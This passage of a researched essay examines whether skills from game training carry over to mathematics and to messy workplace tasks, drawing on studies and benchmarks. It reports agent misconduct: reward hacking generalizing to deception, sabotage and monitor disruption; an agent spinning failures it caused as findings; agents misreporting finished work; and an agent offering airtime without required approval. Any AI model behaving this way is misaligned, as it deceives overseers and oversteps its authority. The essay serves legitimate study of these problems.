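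If training on lookalike games did matter, Astra would still be good at these games, but it would generalize less broadly than it seems to. The private games would be closer to new levels of a familiar game than to new games. A sharp drop in performance on games with a different format but similar demands would suggest this.

### Slay the Spire

Slay the Spire, a commercial card game in which the player builds a deck while climbing a tower, offers some evidence from another format. The cards on offer, the enemies and the route change with each attempt, so memorizing a sequence of moves doesn't help. According to OpenAI, the research organization Epoch AI streamed a run in 2026 in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat the game by operating a computer through Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, showed the same model winning a randomized daily challenge in Slay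 the Spire 2, which came out after the model's training data ends.

The same model scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games. Codex retains reasoning and compacts long conversations, which probably explains some of the difference. The games also differ in how much information the player gets. Cards in Slay the Spire have their effects written on them in English, and players have written years of advice about the original, much of which should apply to a sequel. ARC-AGI-3's games come with no such help. A model could therefore be good at new games that come with written rules and poor at ones it has to work out by experiment.

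OpenAI mentions these wins as examples and gives no win rate, so they show that Sol could beat the game but not how reliably. Still, the wins make it hard to interpret its 7.8% as a general inability to play games it hasn't seen.

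## What carries over from game training to other tasks

An agent that quickly picks up a new game may be no better at anything else. XLand's agents and AdA carried skills from one task to another, but they were tested only in the kind of world they trained in. To find out whether skills from games transfer to other tasks, researchers have to train an agent on games, test it elsewhere, and compare it with an agent that had an equal amount of other training. Otherwise, any gain may come from extra training in general rather than from the games.

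### A drone race

Drone racing pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through gates at more than 100 km an hour, wearing headsets that show the view from the drone's camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a system that flies a racing drone using only the sensors and computer on board.

Swift's policy learned to race in a simulator. A hundred simulated drones flew the course at once, for a total of 100 million steps, which took 50 minutes on one workstation. Part of the reward was for progress:

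progress reward = λ × (d_before − d_after)

Here d is the distance to the next gate and λ is a constant. Swift loses as much reward by flying away from a gate as it gains by approaching it, so it could not build up reward by going in circles like the boat in CoastRunners. Other terms rewarded smooth flying and keeping the next gate in view, and penalized crashes.

The simulator differed from reality in two important ways. Its equations didn't fully capture how the drone moves through real air, and at high speed the camera image blurs, which makes the drone's estimate of its own position drift. The researchers flew the trained policy around the real track for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded the drone's exact position. They used the recordings to model both kinds of error, added these models to the simulator, and trained the policy for another 20 million steps.

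The corrections made a large difference in simulated tests. A policy trained without them flew well under ideal conditions but couldn't finish a lap once the researchers made either the physics or the sensor readings realistic. A policy trained with random variations in both also failed. Swift had the advantage of real flight data, so the researchers also gave the other policies the same model of sensor errors. Those policies improved, but only Swift reliably completed the track.

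The real races took place on a 75-meter course with seven gates, designed by a professional pilot. Three champions had a week to practice on it. Swift won 15 of 25 races: five of nine against Alex Vanover, four of seven against Thomas Bitmatta and six of nine against Marvin Schaepper. An evenly matched racer would win at least that many about 21% of the time, so the results show that Swift raced at the champions' level but not that it was better. It also set the fastest race time, by half a second. It had the advantage of reacting in 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for expert pilots, but the pilots' cameras refreshed four times as often.

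When Swift moved from simulation to a real course, the task kept much of what makes a game easy to learn. The drone still had to pass the gates in order, the course stayed fixed, and Swift had a map of it. The researchers had to model the physics and the sensors, but they did not have to work out what the drone's goal should be.

Swift never practiced recovering from a crash, because a crash ended the training episode in the simulator. Human pilots can hit a gate at full speed and carry on if the drone still flies. Eight of Swift's ten losses involved a collision, four of them with an opponent it could not detect. It could also fail if the lighting changed. Swift is good evidence that a skill can carry over to different physics and sensing, but a race is still a game, so its success is weak evidence about work without a fixed course or an agreed goal.

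### From tic-tac-toe to mathematics

Language models have shown a more surprising kind of transfer. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn Poker, a three-card version of poker. Each model played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did. *SPIRAL* then tested the models on eight sets of questions unrelated to the games, mostly in mathematics. For comparison, it trained other copies to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

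| Model | Before training | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The first three are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had little training in following instructions, and they gained 8 to 10.5 points from self-play. The other two had already been trained to follow instructions, and they gained 2.0 and 1.4 points. Training on Kuhn Poker alone raised the smallest Qwen model to 43.4, almost as high as training on all three games. Practice at reasoning toward a checkable result probably brought out abilities that the base models already had, since a three-card game is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics.

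Liu and colleagues argue that the models learned useful habits of reasoning from the games. One is calculating expected value. For example, a player who holds the lowest card and faces a bet loses 2 chips by calling and 1 by folding, so folding is better. Another is working through a problem case by case, which GPT-4.1 identified in 72% of game transcripts and 71% of mathematics solutions late in training. These similar rates fit the explanation but don't show that the habit came from the games. The comparison of opponents is more convincing, because training against an opponent that moved at random did not improve the models' reasoning. Practice at writing out answers therefore can't be the whole explanation.

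### Equal training on something else

The imitation results show that self-play is a better way to learn from these games, but they don't show that games are better training material than other kinds. *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared games with other material by training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate a larger model's written reasoning, with the same training budget for each kind of material, and averaging its scores on 13 tests.

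| Training material | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5 |
| The three SPIRAL games | 60.6 |
| Reasoning problems without games | 60.8 |
| Newly generated games | 62.5 |

Training on the three hand-written games worked no better than training on ordinary reasoning problems. Training on the generated games worked better, but by only 1.7 points out of a total gain of 17. Most of the gain apparently came from imitating a stronger model's reasoning, whatever the subject. A further stage of self-play raised the score to 64.9, but that score isn't directly comparable with 60.8 because it involved additional training.

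A language model wrote 26 new games inside fixed templates, and a second model wrote its own version of each from the same description. The software rejected any game in which the two versions disagreed about who had won. Variations in rules, board size and notation brought the total to 336. Transfer improved as the number of game families grew, much as more training levels helped agents in Procgen.

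*When Domains Interact* (2026) compared four kinds of training material on the same base model. All four improved its score on a standard mathematics test, with mathematics problems helping most and puzzles least. The paper suggests that the model had already seen so much mathematics in its original training that practice in almost any subject could help it use what it had learned. But the model got better at logic and puzzles mainly by practicing logic and puzzles.

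In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) report a result more favorable to game training. They trained a small Qwen model on 100 game tasks drawn as grids of text characters. The model then scored 63.48% on Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated reasoning problems, beating versions trained on mathematics or code. The main comparison covers one small model and one collection of problems, so it doesn't show that game training would also do better on other tests.

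### Snake with mathematical hints

In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried a similar approach, called ViGaL, using two games to train a model that can read images. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 board, and the model has to name its best and worst next moves. In Rotation, it sees two pictures of an object and decides whether the object has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. The researchers compared the game-trained model with MM-Eureka, which started from the same base model but was trained on mathematics problems.

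| Training | Average of three mathematics tests | GeoMath | Geometry3K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.0 | 45.6 |
| Snake and Rotation | 50.6 | 51.0 | 63.3 |
| Mathematics (MM-Eureka) | 50.1 | 53.1 | 3.8 |

On the mathematics tests, the game-trained model scored half a point higher than the mathematics-trained model, but it had trained on 72,000 game examples, compared with about 12,000 mathematics problems for the other model. Xie and colleagues also report a lead of 28.7 points in geometry, but this depends on MM-Eureka's score of 3.8 on Geometry3K. MM-Eureka scored 45.6 on that test before training, so it probably hadn't lost its ability in geometry, and its answers may have been in a format that the scoring didn't recognize. On GeoMath, the other geometry test, MM-Eureka scored higher than the game-trained model.

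The games' instructions also contained mathematics. Those for Snake gave every position as coordinates and told the model to find the nearest apple by calculating distances. Those for Rotation could include a rotation matrix and a worked example. When the researchers removed the hints from Snake, the model's mathematics average fell from 49.4 to 48.0, barely above the untrained model's 47.7. Removing the hints from Rotation lowered the average less, from 49.3 to 48.9.

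The content of the game did matter. Xie and colleagues trained one model on Snake with randomly chosen moves marked as correct. It averaged 49.4 across mathematics, geometry and questions about scenes of 3D blocks, compared with 49.1 for the untrained model and 62.3 for the model trained with correctly marked moves. The largest part of the latter model's improvement came from the questions about blocks, which are closer to a game board than most mathematics is.

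ViGaL also nearly doubled the model's combined score on seven Atari games it had not trained on, but that total adds up raw points from different games. Ms. Pac-Man accounted for 70% of the increase, and the model's score in Breakout fell from 9 to 0.

### New abilities or better odds?

Training can raise a test score without making any new problem solvable. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has about a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts. Training that raises the 2% to 50% makes the model much more useful, even though the untrained model could already find the answer. This seems to be a large part of what happened with ViGaL. The trained model did better with few attempts, but the untrained model overtook it when both had enough attempts. Xie and colleagues note that reinforcement learning on other material has the same limitation.

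*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) reports a result that is harder to explain this way. A model with 7 billion parameters was further trained only on logic puzzles. The share of very hard mathematics problems that it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 16% to 36%. The further training included both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so the gain can't all be attributed to reinforcement learning. The original model might also have solved some of the newly solved problems if given thousands of attempts.

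Other work from 2026 repeats the basic finding. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) used search to show a model which moves were better and why. Qwen3-4B-Base's win rate in games it had not trained on rose from 15% to 45%, and its average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1 to 36.6. *Stratagem* (2026), which builds on SPIRAL, reports gains in mathematics, general knowledge and programming.

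Several of these replications use the same Qwen base model, so they are not fully independent. SPIRAL's results for Llama suggest that a different model could gain much less. In the search study, transfer also depended on the model and on whether its thinking mode was on.

Too much game training can also undo the benefit. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) trained agents on games in which some players have secret roles. After 180 training steps, the agents won 81.1% of their training games and 54.4% of games they hadn't practiced. With more training, their win rate rose to 85.6% in the training games but fell to 44.7% in the unfamiliar ones, so someone tracking only wins in the training games would have missed the decline. The agents also made more moves that the software running the unfamiliar games could not read, and their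 speeches in the training games became formulaic.

### SIMA 2 and the hope of robots

SIMA 2, an agent from DeepMind, watches the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language, and plays 3D games through a virtual keyboard and mouse. It began as a small Gemini model, learned mostly from recordings of people playing, and then improved through reinforcement learning (*SIMA 2*, 2025). The tests included two games absent from this training: ASKA, a Viking survival game, and Minecraft, where the agent was given a set of tasks.

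In both Minecraft and ASKA, SIMA 2's success rate was more than 10 percentage points higher than that of its predecessor, SIMA 1. It succeeded on some attempts in 26 of the 50 Minecraft task categories. People who played other video games but had never tried these two also found the tasks hard. On their first attempts, they succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks.

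It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from game training. Unlike SIMA 1, SIMA 2 was built on Gemini, so it also had the advantage of the Minecraft material in Gemini's training data. Game training certainly taught SIMA 2 to use the controls. In the games it trained on, the small Gemini model it was built on succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks without game training, and a larger Gemini model at 7.0%. Testing both Gemini models in ASKA and Minecraft, also without game training, would help to separate the effect of game training from that of Gemini's earlier training.

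SIMA 2 also became worse at tasks outside games. It scored 8.4% lower than the original Gemini model on a programming test, 15.4% lower on competition mathematics and 19.5% lower on difficult science questions. The paper calls these losses modest, but they contrast with SPIRAL's gains.

The type of practice probably explains the difference. SIMA 2 mostly learned to reproduce keyboard and mouse actions. When Xie and colleagues used supervised training on their Snake data instead of reinforcement learning, the model's mathematics average also fell, from 47.7 to 38.0. Li and colleagues' models improved through imitation, but they imitated written reasoning as well as moves. A game may therefore help with mathematics mainly by prompting a model to reason in words, in which case skill at the game matters much less.

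DeepMind also let SIMA 2 practice in worlds generated by Genie 3, where one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored the attempts. After practicing in city scenes, the agent did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom. This shows transfer to new surroundings, but both sets of worlds came from the same generator and the tasks were mostly navigation. A Gemini model also judged success again, so an agent could raise its score partly by learning which behavior the Gemini scorer rewards.

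None of these experiments involved controlling a robot. The paper presents robotics as a possible future application, and Moufarek and Bolton were similarly cautious in August 2026, when they wrote that game tasks "may one day transfer to solving problems in the real world." Their next project uses EVE Online, a space game with a player-run economy where plans can take months and losses last. That would remove some of the protections that most games offer, but the research will start in an offline copy, where an agent's mistakes can't affect human players.

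### Do bad habits carry over?

If useful habits can spread from games to mathematics, habits of cheating might spread too. The best evidence comes from a November 2025 Anthropic study, which used programming tasks rather than games and found that reward hacking led to deception and sabotage. Like games, these tasks have a score that software can check and that an agent can sometimes raise without doing the work.

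*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main result in a simple environment built to encourage reward hacking. The researchers trained models four or five times under each condition, and those that had learned to hack their rewards behaved worse on separate tests for misaligned behavior.

Two changes to training reduced the problem. One was to make the environment robust, so that hacking no longer earned reward. The other was to tell the model that exploiting the task is acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting that Anthropic had already used. The model may then learn to exploit tasks when it has permission, without learning to ignore what people want.

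A third method failed. The researchers trained models on artificial documents meant to instill a belief that would have the same protective effect. The models' behavior suggested they had accepted the belief, but reward hacking still made them more misaligned. Even before the reward hacking began, the documents worsened results on some measures, mainly a test of whether the model would disrupt its own monitoring. In another experiment, similar documents did change what models learned from their rewards, but only by creating a new association rather than overriding one the models already had.

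These results make it plausible that a language model could learn bad habits from a game full of exploits and carry them into other tasks, and that a game without exploits would be safer. They don't show that either is true. An Atari policy that learns to exploit a bug can't deceive anybody, because it can only operate a joystick. Language models can talk and use other software, so any bad habits they learn in a game could show up in many more places.

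Games with secret roles provide some direct evidence, which is partly reassuring. Although players in these games often have good reason to lie, *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* found that after training, the share of conversations containing outright falsehoods on an outside test of lying fell from 62% to 47%. Within the games, however, the agents came to prefer accusations that could not be refuted from the record over factual claims that could. They may have learned to avoid getting caught as much as to be honest, and a test that counts only outright falsehoods would show an improvement in either case.

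## How agents that master games do at messier work

Transfer experiments show what an agent gains from practicing on games, but someone deciding whether to deploy a finished agent needs to know whether a high game score predicts good performance at work. There, the goal may be vague, feedback may arrive weeks late, and usually nobody has checked that the task is possible with the time and information available.

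### What counts as messy

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR studied how agents' success depends on how long a task takes a person. It defined messiness by 16 factors and scored tasks, mostly in software, cybersecurity and AI research, giving one point for each factor present. Several factors concern the surroundings, such as whether they change while the agent works, whether the agent has to coordinate with others in real time, and whether it can make an irreversible mistake. Others concern the goal and the feedback, such as whether the agent has to find information it wasn't given, doesn't know exactly how its work will be scored, or has no way to check its own work.

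Agents did worse on messier tasks, even after METR allowed for task length. Each extra point on METR's messiness scale was associated with a drop of about 8 percentage points in the success rate. But newer models improved about as quickly on the messier half of the tasks as on the tidier half. The tasks averaged about 3 points and none had more than 8, so the results cover only the tidier half of the scale. METR thought that writing a good research paper would have at least 9.

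A game from ARC-AGI-3 would get a few of these points, because the player gets no instructions and has to find the goal by experiment. It would get none for irreversible mistakes or for coordinating with other people. An agent could therefore be excellent at working out hidden goals without having been tested on most of the other things that make work messy.

### Automatic tests and human reviewers

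Software tests score code automatically, much as a game engine scores players. In August 2025, METR compared such tests with human judgment by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects whose developers had already written tests for the finished work. The agent passed those tests 38% of the time, but when people reviewed a sample of its code, they found nothing that a project could have accepted as it stood. The usual problems were missing documentation, poor formatting and too few new tests. METR estimated that even the code that passed would have taken a developer 20 to 30 minutes to fix.

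The earlier study had a small sample and tested a model that is now old. In a March 2026 follow-up, METR had project maintainers review code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of software problems. The maintainers would have rejected about half. That code came from agents of 2024 and 2025, so the share may well be lower for current models.

*SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) measured how much of the trouble comes from vague instructions by placing coding agents in a simulated engineering organization with 26 colleagues. Each of the 101 assignments began with a brief handoff, and the agent had to collect the remaining requirements from colleagues and workplace records, which sometimes conflicted. The two leading models passed about 63% of the tests for the new behavior but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments.

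Xuan then gave GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, the complete requirements at the start. The share of tests they passed rose by about 16 percentage points, but they completed no more assignments than before. Vague goals therefore substantially reduced the agents' partial credit, but something else kept them from finishing the assignments.

One possible explanation is that the agents lost track of what remained to be done. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held, partly because agents didn't follow up when someone put off answering. Agents also misjudged their own progress, and 31% of the requirements they reported as completed failed their tests. Most games don't require players to judge whether they have finished a level, because the next one loads only when the current one is complete.

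Human review is slow and expensive, so researchers often have a model do the grading. An AI judge has the same limitations as the AI workers it grades, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In one example, GPT-5.5 turned in a fake 3D rendering. A judge could catch the fake only by opening the project and inspecting the geometry, and a model that can't use the software reliably won't do that.

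### Epoch AI tests its own jobs

Epoch AI, the research organization behind the Slay the Spire run, has tested whether AI agents could do its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes the first attempt, in February 2026, when the researcher Anson Ho chose tasks that he did regularly and judged that the best agents of the time failed all of them.

The October version had 11 tasks from five kinds of work: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each of six models got its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the information a new employee would get (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had one attempt per task and no help.

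Epoch's researchers graded the results by hand against a rubric of what they would expect from an employee's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch was content to automate the task. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. They point out that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to replacing anyone, because the points may have come from the easier items, and Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision.

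The models did best at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and had more trouble with tasks that called for judgment. In a pilot experiment on other models, GPT-6 Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily.

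Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, and none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two of the Claude models matched a contractor's work when they analyzed a data center. In the research tasks, the models tended to recycle existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they struggled to tell which findings mattered. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a serious weakness when feedback comes late, because the agent may have to judge for itself whether its work is good enough.

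Epoch removes tasks once models can do them, so the failure on every task makes models look less capable than they are. It dropped a basic charting task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on the first try most of the time, and its staff now partly automate that step. The remaining tasks can show where models still fall short at Epoch without measuring how much of its work models can do.

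### A simulated day at the office

Larger tests replace the real employer with a simulation. *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026) simulates 56 companies, each with nine business systems, 15 simulated colleagues and a nine-hour workday. The company handbook has 29 documents, according to EconoTimes' *ORGWorld Benchmark Finds AI Agents Struggle in Simulated Workdays* (2026). The agent handles routine requests while advancing a project that involves several departments and includes work only colleagues can do. It has to keep changing its priorities as new events arrive during the day.

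Software checks the business results, the deadlines and whether the agent did anything forbidden. A single missed duty or forbidden action fails the entire day. Claude Fable 5.2 completed 69.6% of the workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon 55.4%. Of the 18 models, 13 completed fewer than 20%.

These totals combine failures of skill with failures of conduct. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026), another simulated workplace, separates them. It has 100 workdays across 60 occupations, in which the technical work is easy and the difficulty comes from other people. A language model plays the coworkers, who have their own goals and authority. Each day has checks for things the agent must do, such as updating a schedule, and must not do, such as sharing a confidence.

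In one workday, the agent is a television programming director, and a network broadcast has pushed a local show off the air. The agent may not offer the show's advertiser a new slot until the sales manager approves it in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra attempted this day three times. It passed every check once, but in the other two attempts it offered the airtime without approval. In one of those, it later tried to withdraw the offer, but the advertiser had already received the email.

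GPT-6.2 Astra was the best agent overall and passed 68.2% of its runs. It passed 84% of the workdays at least once in three tries and 50% every time. If every workday had been equally hard for it, the expected figures would be

at least once: 1 − (1 − 0.682)³ = 97%

every time: 0.682³ = 32%

The real figures are closer together, so the workdays differed in difficulty. The agent reliably completed half of them and never completed about a sixth. On the remaining third, including the advertiser's, it succeeded on some tries and failed on others. Someone who watched one good run on one of those days would have had too much confidence in the agent.

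Across all the models, agents passed 92.8% of the technical checks and 69.7% of the organizational ones. They passed 61.3% of the organizational checks that called for discretion and fairness. Giving the models more time to reason reduced their failures to act by 30%, but their failures to hold back by only 10%. Most games give players little practice at holding back, because they rarely offer a legal and useful move that someone else should decide whether to make.

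Barres and colleagues also had 54 professionals do the workdays. The average agent outperformed them on everything except discretion, where the two were about level, so people failed many of these checks too. The test also contains a disproportionate share of hard cases, because the researchers accepted a task only if at least one of four leading models had failed it at least once. The 61.3% is therefore a poor estimate of how often agents are indiscreet in an ordinary week.

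### Do games and work rank the models alike?

If game scores predict performance at work, the models that do best at games should also do best at work. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are the most useful pair to compare because both have recent ARC-AGI-3 scores and attempted Epoch's tasks.

| Test | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, standard harness | 81.2% | 70.3% |
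| ARC-AGI-3, Provider Adapter | 97.7% | 100% |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, November 2026 | 82% | 65% |

The two models rank in the same order on the games and the work with the standard harness, but in opposite orders with the adapter. The standard harness arguably tests how well a model keeps useful notes, which may also help with long office tasks, while the adapter is closer to how companies use these models. But when both models score above 97%, the difference between their scores is too small to predict much.

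Tests of professional work also disagree with each other. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 206 tasks in 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although they rated it poorly at software engineering. ARC-AGI-3 predicts the order of these two models correctly or in reverse, depending on which harness and which work test are used.

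Two models could never settle the matter anyway. If two tests had nothing to do with each other, the chance that they would put n models in exactly the same order is

P(same order) = 1 / n!

If skill at games had no bearing on messier work, two models would still rank in the same order on both one time in two, three models one time in six, and four models one time in 24. Bringing the odds of a coincidence below 5% would therefore take at least four models in perfect agreement, all using the same harness and doing the same work.

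The October leaders tied on Epoch's tasks, so comparing them doesn't help here, but they did differ on ordinary benchmarks. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and Fable 5.1 scored 164. On the software version of the index, Fable 5.1 led 167 to 164, so the order of two models this close depends on the kind of work.

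Between GPT-6 Astra in September and its successor in November, the score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from 62.7% to 70.3%, while the average on Epoch's tasks was 65% in both reports. This is what one would expect if getting better at games didn't make a model better at work. But with only 11 tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on one of them moves the average by nine points, so a small improvement could easily have gone unnoticed.

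CoworkerBench covers more models, though it allows a comparison with a general index instead of games. Barres and colleagues tested 11 models and correlated their results with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The correlation, r, was 0.30 for checks on keeping confidences and 0.87 for all the other checks, where 0 means that two measures are unrelated and 1 means that they rise together perfectly. The index therefore accounts for about 9% (r squared) of the variation between models on keeping confidences and about 76% on the other checks.

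If a game score behaves like the index, it will predict fairly well whether an agent gets things done, but poorly whether it can keep a secret. However, a correlation of 0.30 across only 11 models is weak evidence either way. If each model counts as one data point, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

### Other differences between games and work

GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on unfamiliar games in September and 65% on Epoch's work tasks in October. This fits the view that games make agents look more capable than they are, but the games and the tasks differ in many ways besides messiness.

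Task length alone could explain a gap of about this size. The median successful attempt at an ARC-AGI-3 candidate game took a person 8.1 minutes. An ORGWorld day lasts nine simulated hours, about 67 times as long. If an agent has a 99.5% chance of getting through any eight-minute stretch without a mistake that ruins the result, its chance of getting through the day is 0.995⁶⁷, or about 71%, which is close to Fable 5.2's real score. This is only an illustration, since agents can often repair their mistakes, but it doesn't assume that games and offices demand different kinds of skill.

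The pass mark matters just as much. An agent finishes a game by reaching its end, but an employee has to meet every requirement the employer cares about. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes 91 tasks from projects that would take several weeks, with thousands of emails, messages and data files to search. Claude Fable 5 met a larger share of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them in only 3% of tasks. Both figures are needed, because the 3% alone would make the model look almost useless and the average share of criteria met would hide how rarely it completed a task.

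Raising the pass mark can have the same effect inside a game. Epoch's Slay the Spire benchmark now provides the win rates that earlier demonstrations lacked. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra wins 98% of runs at the base difficulty and 17% at the hardest, where the best human players win an estimated 85%. The rules, the controls and the kind of feedback barely change between the two settings. So when an agent does very well at a game and badly at a job, one possible reason is that the game was set to an easy difficulty.

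The effect of prior knowledge is harder to separate out. ARC Prize designed its games to require almost none, while Epoch's tasks call for familiarity with the organization's style and standards. A new employee would also lack that familiarity at first, but could ask questions and learn from corrections. Epoch gave agents a single attempt without help, so its results are closer to an employee's work on the first day than after a year.

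Grading could bias the scores in either direction. Human reviewers can notice a crowded chart or a meaningless finding that a program would miss, but they can also disagree with each other or prefer the house style to a good alternative. Models used in their place make errors too. When Barres and colleagues had five models grade simulated workdays without the researchers' list of checks, four missed more than half of the failures.

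The best way to measure the effect of tidiness is to keep the job the same and change only how carefully someone has prepared the materials. *WorkWorlds* (2026) compares a benchmark task to an interview case, where the interviewer has already selected the relevant facts, whereas an employee has to find them among a company's old files. Agents met 76.7% of the criteria when given materials that experts had prepared, and 68.0% when given everything an employee could see instead.

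That loss of 8.7 points is modest, and some of it is ordinary difficulty, since a person would also need longer to search a whole company's files than a tidy folder. Careful preparation seems to make agents look more capable than they would be in a real office, but this effect is much smaller than the gap between GPT-6 Astra's game scores and its work scores. The rest of that gap must have other causes, and length, knowledge, grading and the pass mark are all plausible.

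### Messy work is improving too

Agents have also quickly become better at messy tasks. On Epoch's work, they went from failing every task in February 2026 to meeting 65% of the criteria in October and 82% in November. These figures come from different sets of tasks and different ways of grading, so they can't be treated as a single trend, but they clearly show improvement. After the February trial, Ho forecast that agents would stop failing completely before the end of the decade. By the looser standard of partial credit, they did so in less than a year, and Epoch has since given part of one task to a model.

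Long computer tasks show a similar improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports results on OSWorld 2.0, a test in which agents operate ordinary software. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task, and GPT-6 Astra, from September, scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report rapid improvement in the abilities relevant to AI research and development, and add that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

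Progress has been slower where the agent has to come up with something new. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had models look for a training method as good as one from a recent paper the models had never seen. The models ran experiments on thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, and their best efforts achieved 15% of the improvement that the human researchers' method gave. The task had a clear goal and measurable results, which made it tidier than much of Epoch's work, so messiness can't be the only thing that makes a task hard for an agent.

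All of this weakens the case for blaming games in particular. Hong and colleagues describe similar problems with benchmarks in general. Researchers choose tasks that are easy to grade and set the difficulty to distinguish new models from old ones, and companies sometimes train for the test. A set of mathematics questions with an answer key isn't a game, but it too has a clear goal, a checkable result and a guarantee that every problem can be solved. An agent that depends on those features will look better on these questions than at messier work, just as it does in games.

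Benchmarks built from professional work can have the same features. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (February 2026), Brand and Burnham reviewed three such benchmarks and expected progress on them to accompany real usefulness. But they found the tasks so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not mean a model could do a whole job. The more useful distinction may therefore be between tasks prepared for a test, including games and most benchmarks, and work that nobody has prepared in this way.

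The tasks in the simulated offices are also meant to be solvable. Wong's team checked that every ORGWorld day was solvable, and Barres and colleagues revised their tasks after outside reviewers found problems with them. Both steps made sense because failing an impossible task reveals nothing about an agent's skill. But these workdays, like ARC-AGI-3's games, can't show whether an agent would recognize an impossible task. Researchers could test for this by including a few impossible tasks and giving credit to agents that report the problem instead of handing in work that only looks finished.
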